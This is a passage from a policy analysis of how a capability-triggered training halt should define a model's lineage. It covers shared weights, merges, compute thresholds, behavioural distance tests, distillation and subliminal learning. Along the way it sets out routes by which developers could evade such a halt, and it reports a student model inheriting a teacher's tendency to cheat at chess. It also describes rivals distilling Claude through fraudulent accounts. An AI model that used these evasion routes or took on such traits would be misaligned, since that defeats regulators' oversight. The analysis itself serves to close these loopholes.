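The European guidelines avoid most of this problem for the original developer, since the one-third rule applies only to outsiders. A halt should keep that limit, but it would not be enough, because a licensee with enough computers could still train its copy of M past the one-third threshold. Under a better rule, heavy modification would add responsibility but never remove a model from the lineage. Any model built on M's weights would stay covered however long somebody trained it, and the developer would need some other way, such as testing, to show that a distant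 descendant was safe.

### Adding up the total

Lawmakers can avoid deciding when a modified model becomes a new one by counting all the training that went into it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that fine-tuning probably counts towards Europe's 10^25 threshold, because the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The American Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its own threshold.

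California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. M's total after case 3 is 5.5×10^26. Splitting the training into smaller rounds would not lower the total, because ten rounds of 2×10^25 operations count the same as one of 2×10^26.

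A total cannot identify a model's parent, though, because an unrelated model can have the same total. A halt on one lineage could still use the method by keeping a running total for each pre-training run and everything built on it, without using that total to decide which models descend from the run.

New York's lawmakers also tried to include students. The version of the state's RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the student cost more than $5 million. The student in case 6 would have met that definition if its computation had cost that much, even though it shared no weights with M. New York later reworked the Act to bring it closer to SB 53, which has no separate clause on distillation, so the June text is a useful example for drafting but may not match the law as finally enacted.

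### Substantial modification

For "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools and medical devices, European law has a test that does not depend on computation. A provider must assess such a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after release that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose.

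The test depends on having an assessed starting point. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, notes that general-purpose systems usually lack one. Even where one exists, the provider has some choice over how broad to make the first assessment. In one of the paper's examples, the maker of a hospital risk-scoring system retrains it under a plan declared in advance. The retraining probably isn't a substantial modification, but it could reduce the reliability of a separate alarm system that uses the scores.

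A halt that used this test would give developers a reason to plan broadly. A developer could list a year of reinforcement learning in its first assessment of M, then argue that none of it was a modification. M also has no single intended purpose against which to compare a change. CERRE expected further Commission guidance on substantial modification, which could make the test clearer for high-risk systems without giving M a baseline.

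Ferrario (2026) defines the idea more exactly in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. A system stays the same over time if it keeps its function, the requirements that make it trustworthy, and the degree to which it meets them. Two systems are the same at a given moment if they match in all these respects. He argues that the AI Act deals with sameness over time through the concept of substantial modification, but has no test of its own for whether two systems are the same at a given moment.

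A halt also needs an answer to the second question, because it has to deal with siblings and licensed copies that exist alongside M. But a test based on function does not depend on descent, so an unrelated company's system could count as the same system as M, and M could become a different system after extra safety training. Ferrario's criteria are more useful for deciding whether an old safety certificate still applies to an updated product.

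### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) also propose two ways to measure how much a model's behaviour changes after modification, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service. They argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so policymakers have to choose the threshold.

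Their preferred method scores both models on four broad mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and adds up the differences. If C_o,i is the original's score on ability i and C_a,i is the altered model's score, the distance is

d = Σ |C_o,i − C_a,i|.

If the original scores 4, 5, 4 and 5, and the altered model scores 4, 5, 5 and 6, the distance is 2. This measure usefully adds up over successive changes, provided that no ability rises in one round and falls in the next. A developer could not hide a large improvement by splitting it into ten small steps, as long as the regulator compared the final model with the original.

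The second method compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would give the same answer about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

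Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to check them all. They accept that it will miss a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious weakness for a halt, because the capability that triggers it may be that narrow. A developer could train a sibling model in the forbidden skill while barely changing its four broad scores. Question-by-question tests on the dangerous subject would be more likely to detect this.

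Neither measure shows whether a change made the model safer. A model that has lost the dangerous ability and one that has become much better at it may be equally far from M. If the halt exempted any model that differed enough from M, it would exempt both. This is the same problem as in case 3, but with behaviour in place of computation. The halt needs a test for the dangerous ability itself, which a general measure of sameness can't replace.

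Behavioural tests also come too late to decide whether training may start. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. Testing is better suited to deciding whether to lift the halt on a finished descendant.

Even when a change in a model is clearly measured, someone must still judge whether it is legally substantial. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The report treats this as evidence of a possible substantial modification, but notes that the AI Act sets no numerical threshold. It does not establish when the change appeared, because nobody had analysed the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. In a halt, without that analysis, it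 would be hard to know which earlier checkpoint was safe to resume from.

The main reason to use computation instead is that extensive tests take time and expertise, and the regulator would have to repeat them for each new version. A developer can work out its computation from its hardware and the length of the run. But computation is only a proxy. As *AI Model Registries* (2024) points out, fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. Computation is therefore least reliable as a measure for small modifications, which are also the easiest to carry out unnoticed.

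A registry, an official list on which developers must enter their models, could reduce testing by holding one entry per model family. The family would have the classification of its most capable member, so weaker members would not each need a full set of tests. If M crossed the trigger, the halt would cover every model in its entry.

This would also make the developer commit to a family before it knew which model would cause trouble. Defining the family broadly would save on testing and paperwork, but a halt would then do more damage. If developers came to expect halts, they would probably register every product separately and do the extra testing and paperwork, so the registry would need its own rule for which models belong together. Europe's pre-training rule could be used for models that share weights, but students and restarts would need separate rules.

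## Descent through shared weights

Sharing weights is the most direct form of descent. A developer loads the numbers in one model's file, changes some or all of them, and saves the result as another model. The second model starts with everything the first one learned, so the developer doesn't have to repeat that training. Cases 1 to 5 all involve weights from M's pre-training run, but the developer starts from M itself only in cases 3 and 4.

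### How weights pass from one model to another

Copying a model leaves its weights unchanged. Quantising it rounds each weight to a coarser scale. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and usually makes the model slightly less capable. Neither operation needs training, so a training halt doesn't forbid them. The lineage should still include the resulting files, because anyone who has one can train it further.

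Fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning and continued pre-training (more next-token training on new data) differ in their data and scoring, but they do the same thing to the weights:

new weights = old weights + change, or W′ = W + ΔW.

In full fine-tuning, the algorithm may adjust every weight. In low-rank fine-tuning, the developer freezes W and trains only ΔW, stored as the product of two narrow tables of numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full change has about 16.8 million entries. A change of rank 16 needs two tables of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many. Developers often share this change as a separate file, called an adapter, which works only with the original model. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters.

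A halt has to cover the differences in weights between a finished model and its base model, as well as the finished model itself. A developer that deletes the finished model but keeps the base model and a file of those differences can rebuild it by adding the differences to the base model's weights.

The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a coding model from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. After each reinforcement learning step, it sent the computers running the model only the differences from the previous version. These compressed to a few gigabytes, even though the algorithm could adjust every weight. A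 full copy would take about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Many such small steps contributed to a much better coding model.

Pruning sets the weights that contribute least to zero, so each pruned weight changes by the negative of its original value. Developers usually then train the remaining weights a little to recover lost performance. Traces of the parent survive this too, and *modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten recent papers on signs of descent that survive operations such as fine-tuning, pruning and quantising.

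Merging combines models of the same shape. The simplest merge is a weighted average. If W_M is M's weights, W_S is the sibling's and α is a number between 0 and 1, then

W_merged = αW_M + (1 − α)W_S.

In case 4 both models come from the same base, W_0. If Δ_M and Δ_S are the changes that post-training made to each, the formula becomes

W_merged = W_0 + αΔ_M + (1 − α)Δ_S.

Merging keeps the whole base and dilutes only the changes made after it. With α = 0.1, the new model has a tenth of M's changes. That may be too little for it to show the dangerous ability, but a developer that still has the sibling can subtract the sibling's part, multiply the rest by ten and recover M almost exactly. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most of the gain from merging comes from the first few models and that gains fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number merged.

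Expansion puts a small model's weights into a larger network. A common version, upcycling, starts from a dense network, which uses every weight for every token. The result is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes one method, in which the developer cuts up parts of each layer, copies the pieces into several experts and sets up the router so that the larger model gives the same output as the old one when training starts. If the old model was M, this initial match is a good reason not to count the training that follows as a new pre-training run.

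Some methods discard part of what they copy. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) resets some of the copied weights to random values, because plain copies learn quickly at first but fall behind over long training. The resulting model used 5.9 billion weights at a time and performed about as well as a 13-billion-weight dense model that took about four times as much computation to train. Some of that saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, so the figure overstates the benefit of the inherited weights.

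Expansion often isn't worth it for a developer planning from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) finds that the advantage of expansion shrinks as more computation is spent training the small model first. The team behind the open Olmo models trains its mixtures of experts from the beginning, but according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), expansion may still be attractive when a suitable dense checkpoint already exists and the further training will be short. A developer under a halt could easily be in that position, since it already has M and has a reason to hurry.

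None of these formulas proves descent. For any two models of the same shape, even unrelated ones, someone can subtract one set of weights from the other and call the result ΔW. One model descends from another if its training started from the other's weights, however much training has changed them since.

### Why descent branches

A developer can start several runs from the same checkpoint, so descent forms a branching graph. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives formal definitions for the simple case in which the root is a pre-trained model and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights it started from. A model's ancestors are the models on the path from the root to it, and its siblings are the other models with the same parent.

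A model made by merging others can have two or more parents. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew an arrow from each documented parent to its child. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivation, and without them the arrows formed trees, in which each model has at most one parent. The arrows never formed a loop, because a model cannot be its own ancestor.

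One model family tree starts with IBM's granite-3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. The base has 18 direct children: five fine-tuned models and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18 have children, and the other 128 derivatives descend from those two. A halt on one of the 16 childless models would cover only that model, while a halt on the base and its descendants would cover 147.

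The most connected model in a family may also be a finished product. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models descended from the Qwen 2.5-7B checkpoint and found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained version, had the most connections.

Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tuned siblings were more alike, on average, than parents and children were. The comparison used descriptive data such as licences, languages and tasks. Models that match on these can differ greatly in ability, so the finding does not by itself justify halting M's siblings.

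### How far back a halt should reach

M's checkpoints run from the random starting weights through the 60% checkpoint and the base model to M. If M crosses the trigger, its descendants clearly belong to the lineage, but whether its ancestors and siblings do is less clear. A halt could cover only M's descendants, everything built from M's base model, or everything trained from the last checkpoint that tested below the trigger. The table applies each cut-off to the five cases.

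| Case | Relation to M | Descendants of M only | Everything from M's base model | Everything from the last checkpoint below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkpoint at 60% of pre-training | Ancestor | Free | Free | Covered if that last checkpoint is from 60% or earlier |
| 2. New reinforcement learning on the base | Sibling | Free | Covered | Covered if it is the base or earlier |
| 3. Further training of M | Child | Covered | Covered | Covered |
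| 4. Merge of M with a sibling | Child of two parents | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 5. Existing sibling | Sibling | Free | Covered | Covered if it is the base or earlier |

Covering only M's descendants is the easiest rule to explain, but it is also the easiest to avoid, because the developer can go back to the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning. That would take 1×10^26 operations, a quarter of M's total training compute.

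Starting the lineage at the base model closes that route but leaves another that takes almost as little compute. If the developer kept a checkpoint from 99% of the way through pre-training, it can redo the last 1% with 3×10^24 operations, call the result a new base model and apply the same reinforcement learning. This takes only 3% more compute than starting from the original base model. From the checkpoint in case 1, the developer would need 1.2×10^26 operations to finish pre-training and 1×10^26 for reinforcement learning, together 55% of M's total.

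The third cut-off locates the ability better, because the ability must have appeared between the last checkpoint that passed and M. But more testing makes the halt narrower. If a checkpoint halfway through M's reinforcement learning passed, the halt would cover only what came after it, which excludes cases 2 and 5. The developer could also return to a slightly earlier checkpoint and train forward again. A checkpoint that passes is below the trigger now, but one more round of training may take it over.

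To prevent the developer from going back to an earlier checkpoint, the halt has to cover every checkpoint of M's pre-training run and everything built from any of them. The European guidelines already treat later development by the original provider this way. The halt would then cover even a checkpoint from the first 1% of pre-training, but the developer loses little by giving that up because it took only 3×10^24 operations to train. A more serious drawback is that the halt would also stop siblings that share all of M's pre-training but never had its dangerous ability. How often that would happen depends on how much of the ability comes from pre-training.

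### How much post-training adds

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between eliciting an ability and creating one, either of which can raise a model's test score. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes the model do more reliably what it could already do some of the time, and creates one if the model can now do something previously out of its reach.

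Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a better method of sampling answers from base models, with no further training. On mathematics, programming and science questions, the results were about as good as those from a common form of reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved after reinforcement learning, but for which the base model's most likely answer was wrong. The base model's average success rate on one random attempt was 23.5%, and it solved each problem within 64 attempts.

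*Select and Improve* (2026) offers an explanation, also from mathematics. Reinforcement learning made the model use some reasoning patterns more often and chain them better, but the patterns had to be in the pre-training data already. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that post-training can never bring out an ability that pre-training did not supply.

That claim is too strong. The study of the 29 problems also found that 2,000 more steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% in another run, and it attributes part of this gain to better reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught a base model to combine skills it already had in ways it had never seen, and the new combinations transferred to other tasks. On this account, the effect of post-training depends on the state of the base model. Cursor reports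 that both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose during Composer 2's reinforcement learning. The best score should have risen much less if training had only made known solutions more frequent. Cursor is describing its own product, but its training was at a far larger scale than the academic experiments.

Even elicitation can matter a great deal for a capability trigger. If a base model gives the right answer on 5% of attempts, 64 attempts have about a 96% chance of producing it at least once. In mathematics, a program can pick out the correct answer, but a novice trying to make a biological weapon usually can't tell which of 64 answers would work. A base model with a rare ability may therefore be of little use to the novice until post-training makes the ability reliable. Weapon-making also involves many steps, and a model could know each step but be unable to combine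 them.

Both effects count against exempting M's base model from the halt. If M's post-training mostly elicited the ability, the base already has it in a less reliable form, and M's siblings probably do too. If post-training created the ability, the base may be below the trigger, but the developer knows that 1×10^26 operations of reinforcement learning were enough to push it past. This second case supports exempting only existing siblings, which may never have had the training that created the ability.

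A halt that covers every model from the same pre-training run could stop a great deal of work. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. This is an analysts' claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. If the claim is right, halting one of those models and everything else built on the same base would have stopped development of OpenAI's whole flagship line.

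### The inherited share

A halt could instead release a model once enough of its training is new. The simplest measure is the share of computation inherited from the halted model:

inherited share = inherited computation / (inherited computation + added computation).

In case 3 the developer adds 1.5×10^26 operations to M's 4×10^26, so M's share of the total is 4/5.5, or 73%. After 4×10^26 added operations it would be 50%, and after 1.2×10^27 it would be 25%. If the rule exempted models below 50%, the developer could avoid the halt by slightly more than doubling the total number of training operations. M's share falls even if every added operation strengthens the dangerous ability.

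Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training, The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning, which leaves about 15% for the base.

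Coding ability rose as the share fell. On Cursor's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On a later version of the test, Composer 2 scored 52.2% and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. The gap between Kimi and Composer 2 was much smaller on one public test, SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi. Still, if the halt had targeted an ability close to coding, such as finding security flaws, a 50% rule would have exempted both Composer models while they were probably getting better at it.

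The share also depends on what people count. The figure for Composer 2 covers pre-training and the figure for Composer 2.5 covers all computation, so they aren't strictly comparable. The share is even more ambiguous for merged models. Suppose the sibling in case 4 had its own 1×10^26 operations of reinforcement learning. Together the two models took 5×10^26 operations, counting their shared base once, and M accounts for 4×10^26 of them, or 80%. But if the developer gives M a weight of 0.1 in the average, it could argue that M's share is 10%.

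An any-inheritance rule avoids these disputes by covering every model whose training started from any of the halted weights, even if what it inherited is trivial. For example, a developer might reuse only M's table of token representations, the numbers that stand for each word or piece of a word, and train everything else from random values. The rule would cover the resulting model even though it might have none of M's dangerous ability. But a developer that wants its model to be exempt can replace such a table with fairly little compute. If an inherited part takes a lot of compute to replace, it probably carries a good deal of what M learned, which is a reason to keep the model covered.

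A better objection is that a permanent rule covering any inheritance from M would still bind distant descendants. After many generations of training, a model may have little in common with M beyond its starting point. Testing such a model for the dangerous ability can address this objection. The share a model inherited from M can at most help decide which descendants to test first.

### Reuse and expansion under compute thresholds

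Legal rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation have a similar problem. A developer can build a stronger model from an old one without using enough computation in the new run to exceed the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* examines several ways to do this and proposes a remedy for each.

For fine-tuning, the paper proposes counting the added computation only when it exceeds 15% of the computation used in the original training. The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula in which a model's prediction error is proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.15. Random variation between runs is about 1%, so one can be confident that a 2% improvement is real. Reaching that improvement takes 14.4% more computation, which the paper rounds up to 15%.

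For M, 15% of pre-training is 4.5×10^25 operations, so its 1×10^26 operations of reinforcement learning would count. As a boundary for a halt, though, the 15% figure has little to do with the danger. It describes average prediction error under more pre-training, while a trigger measures one ability that may improve much faster with targeted training. The paper cites a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

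The paper groups distillation under model reuse with two other techniques that use an existing model to train a new one. Kickstarting also uses a teacher but lets the student surpass it. Reincarnation speeds up reinforcement learning by drawing on agents trained earlier. The paper estimates that these techniques can reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten. Some of the evidence comes from reinforcement-learning experiments published in 2018 and 2022, so the reduction for a model like M could be quite different.

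One remedy is to divide the threshold by ten for reused models, which would lower Europe's from 10^25 to 10^24 operations. The other is to regulate any new model whose teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the new model's size or whether the developer released the teacher. The second is much closer to what a halt needs because it depends on how the models are related. A lower threshold would cover more small models, including many unrelated to M.

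The paper estimates that expanding a small model into a large one saves 20% to 76% of the computation needed to train the large model from scratch. In one experiment it cites, the expanded models reached the same performance with about half the computation, and training the small starting model took only 1% of the total. The paper again proposes a lower threshold for models made this way, at half the usual figure, or at a fifth to allow for the largest savings. Europe's threshold would fall to 5×10^24 or 2×10^24 operations. A lower threshold is sensible for deciding whether a model is powerful enough to regulate, but in a halt on M, an expanded version should count as a descendant however much computation the expansion saved.

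### Cases 1 to 5

The halt should cover cases 3 and 4 without any threshold. Both start from weights that have already crossed the trigger, and neither more training nor dilution reliably removes the ability. In case 4, the halt should cover even a merge with a very small α, because the developer can recover M from the merged model and the sibling. Any training halt needs an exception for safety work, and that exception would apply here too, under supervision.

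Cases 1, 2 and 5 start from weights that may be below the trigger. The halt should cover them by default because they share M's pre-training, but testers can examine these weights on its first day. Testers should release a model from the halt only if it stays below the trigger after some deliberate training in the dangerous skill. Anthropic's old margin of 1% of total training cost, about 4×10^24 operations for M, would be a reasonable amount. Testers should also let the model use plenty of computation per answer, because the paper on legal loopholes estimates that 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can substitute for roughly a hundredfold increase in training computation.

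A model's release from the halt should last only as long as the test supports it. If 4×10^24 operations of targeted training did not bring out the ability, the developer may add up to that much ordinary training before the next test. This rule helps most in Case 5, where a harmless sibling could soon return to normal product work because most fine-tuning needs far less computation than the limit.

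In case 2, the developer would have to pass about 25 rounds of testing to repeat M's reinforcement learning in full. If the base already has the ability in a weak form, it would fail the first round. If the ability comes from the reinforcement learning, a later round should detect the ability as it returns. Under the same rule, the developer in case 1 could resume training from the 60% checkpoint, but slowly, because finishing pre-training would take about 30 rounds before any reinforcement learning began. At that pace, a developer might prefer to start again from random weights, unless the halt also covers restarts.

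## Descent through a model's outputs

A developer can pass on much of what M has learned by training another model on M's answers, without copying any of M's weights. The new model may be much smaller than M and have a different design, so comparing the two weights files would show no connection. A halt that covers only models sharing M's weights would not apply to it.

### How distillation works

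The developer starts with a set of prompts, often many thousands of them. The teacher answers each one, and the developer usually throws out answers that are wrong or badly formatted. The student then trains on the prompts and the remaining answers, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more probable, one token at a time. If x is the prompt, y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the teacher's answer and p_S is the probability that the student gives to each, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

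L = −(1/N) Σ log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Distillation on text written by another model uses the same loss formula as ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. Only the author of the text differs, so an inspector cannot identify distillation from the loss in the training code and has to know where the text came from.

A developer that runs the teacher on its own computers can use more than the text. At every position the teacher gives a probability to each possible next token, and the student can learn to match all of these. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

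D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where p_T is the teacher's probability and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.18, and it reaches zero only when the student's three numbers equal the teacher's. A written answer would have shown the student only which token the teacher happened to pick. Customers of a paid service usually see just the text, so a developer can generally distil its own model more efficiently than a rival can.

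In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, had small models continue ordinary documents while a teacher scored every token, so the students never trained on text the teacher had generated. A developer could distil M this way without breaking a halt that covered only "text generated by M", which is why "outputs" has to include probabilities.

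### Weaker ties

A developer can also mix M's writing into the pre-training data of a new model. M might write textbooks or worked problems, which the new model learns to predict along with human-written text. This training uses the same loss as distillation and differs from it only in degree. In case 7, M wrote 20% of the data.

M can also grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek using Claude, Anthropic's model, as a grader. A grade carries little information, at most one bit for pass or fail and about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10, but it can be the information the new model lacks. If that model only occasionally produces a working weapon design and M can recognise which designs work, M's grades can train it to produce working designs reliably.

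The loosest tie is labour, in which M may write the training code for its successor, run the experiments and fix the faults, but the successor never trains on anything M wrote. In the other ties, M's output enters the training signal as text to imitate, probabilities, scores or tasks to practise. Tasks are included because, according to Anthropic, some rivals used Claude to produce tens of thousands of them for reinforcement learning.

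### What a student takes from its teacher

In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on the answers of R1, its reasoning model. One of them, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, is about a hundredth of R1's size. It has two kinds of parent, since its starting weights came from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba and its later training data came from R1.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced the reasoning of this model and two other students. They had each student answer hard mathematics and science questions that were not in its training data. They then calculated each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after distillation, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if it was clearly more probable under the teacher than under the original student, and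 to the student if the reverse was true. If those two probabilities were roughly equal but distillation had changed the student's, usually upwards, they called the sentence boosted.

Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the total, averaged over positions in the answer. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach, and they were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the two smaller students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers. To test the connection between teacher sentences and correct answers, Liu and colleagues trained new students on the answers with the most teacher sentences. These students' average scores were 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than those of students trained on randomly chosen answers.

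The work mostly covers models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and a sentence to which the teacher assigns a high probability may not have come from the teacher. Still, it is good evidence that a student can apply its teacher's way of reasoning to new problems. It also shows that distillation can bring out patterns the student already had. If a student of M crosses the capability trigger, the score alone will not be enough to tell how much of the ability came from M.

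### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Letting a student learn from M may not be safe even if the data has nothing to do with the dangerous subject, because a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They made a teacher model prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. The preference carried over when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

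A liking for owls is harmless, and a simple instruction can produce it in a model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills could also pass from one model to another through unrelated outputs. They fine-tuned a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. After removing anything about counting or spelling, they trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the answers. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control trained on answers to the same prompts from a model without the counting training scored 26.6%. When they limited the fine-tuning of both teacher and student to one type of layer, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

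The student could already count letters, though poorly. To test a skill that was new to it, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have seen in pre-training. When a student learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When a student learned from the written text alone, its predictions explained none of the variation, although it learned the right answer format.

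Tendencies passed through lists of numbers as well. Students of a teacher that cheated at a chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and its students did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and on no others. Dubiński and colleagues present these artificial set-ups as proof that such transfer is possible, and do not claim that it matters in commercial training.

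A lineage definition depends more on whether the effect needs a shared starting model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from another family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, practically the same as its control at 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which also used lists of numbers, reports no transfer of three animal preferences in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen families. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. Among their small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same starting model as the teacher showed a stronger preference than any control, and the group's median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the initial random weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

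Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it disappeared when they replaced LoRA, the standard form of low-rank fine-tuning, with full fine-tuning. It also usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. The mechanism may involve only a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the research beyond text, cites earlier work in which most of the transfer vanished once researchers masked the rare tokens that teachers with different traits would have predicted differently.

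The strongest form of this effect mostly concerns models that a halt on M already covers because they share M's pre-training. The exception is a sibling that testers have released from the halt (case 5). If the developer then trained that sibling on M's answers about cookery, it might regain some of the dangerous ability. A released sibling should therefore stay exempt only as long as the developer keeps all of M's outputs out of its training, however harmless they look.

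### Abilities that stay behind

A student that starts from random weights can also fail to inherit an ability, even when it copies its teacher closely. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. A short round of fine-tuning on Korean text brought the language back. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights, the student picked up the English but learned Korean from fine-tuning far more slowly than the suppressed model had. In some tests it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. Suppressing multiplication and division gave similar results for most of the unlearning methods.

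Another of their experiments separates the effect of weights from the effect of outputs. They trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had seen only English, until the two gave practically identical outputs. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, while a model that started from random weights and had the same training did not, so the old weights still held a latent ability that the model had stopped showing.

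Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one first:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the old weights are gone). They then repaired the damaged copy by distillation. More damage made the ability harder to recover but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. On a test of knowledge related to weapons, they used a mild setting (α = 0.25) on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. The ability became harder to recover, but the score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average.

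The experiments used small models, and Korean is easier to separate from English than weapon-making skill is from biology. But the experiments suggest a possible way out of a halt. The developer could suppress the dangerous ability in M, distil the result into new weights, and have testers try to bring the ability back. This would be a good use of the halt's exception for safety work.

The result also complicates Anthropic's claim that models its rivals illicitly distill are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and so spread dangerous abilities without protection. If nobody asks the teacher anything it would refuse, the student may well fail to learn refusals, but it also gets no forbidden answers from the teacher. The student can still become dangerous if it picks up general reasoning skill from the teacher and applies it to what it learned about biology in its own pre-training.

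### Students that belong to a rival

A student of M may belong to a company that the halt does not bind. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

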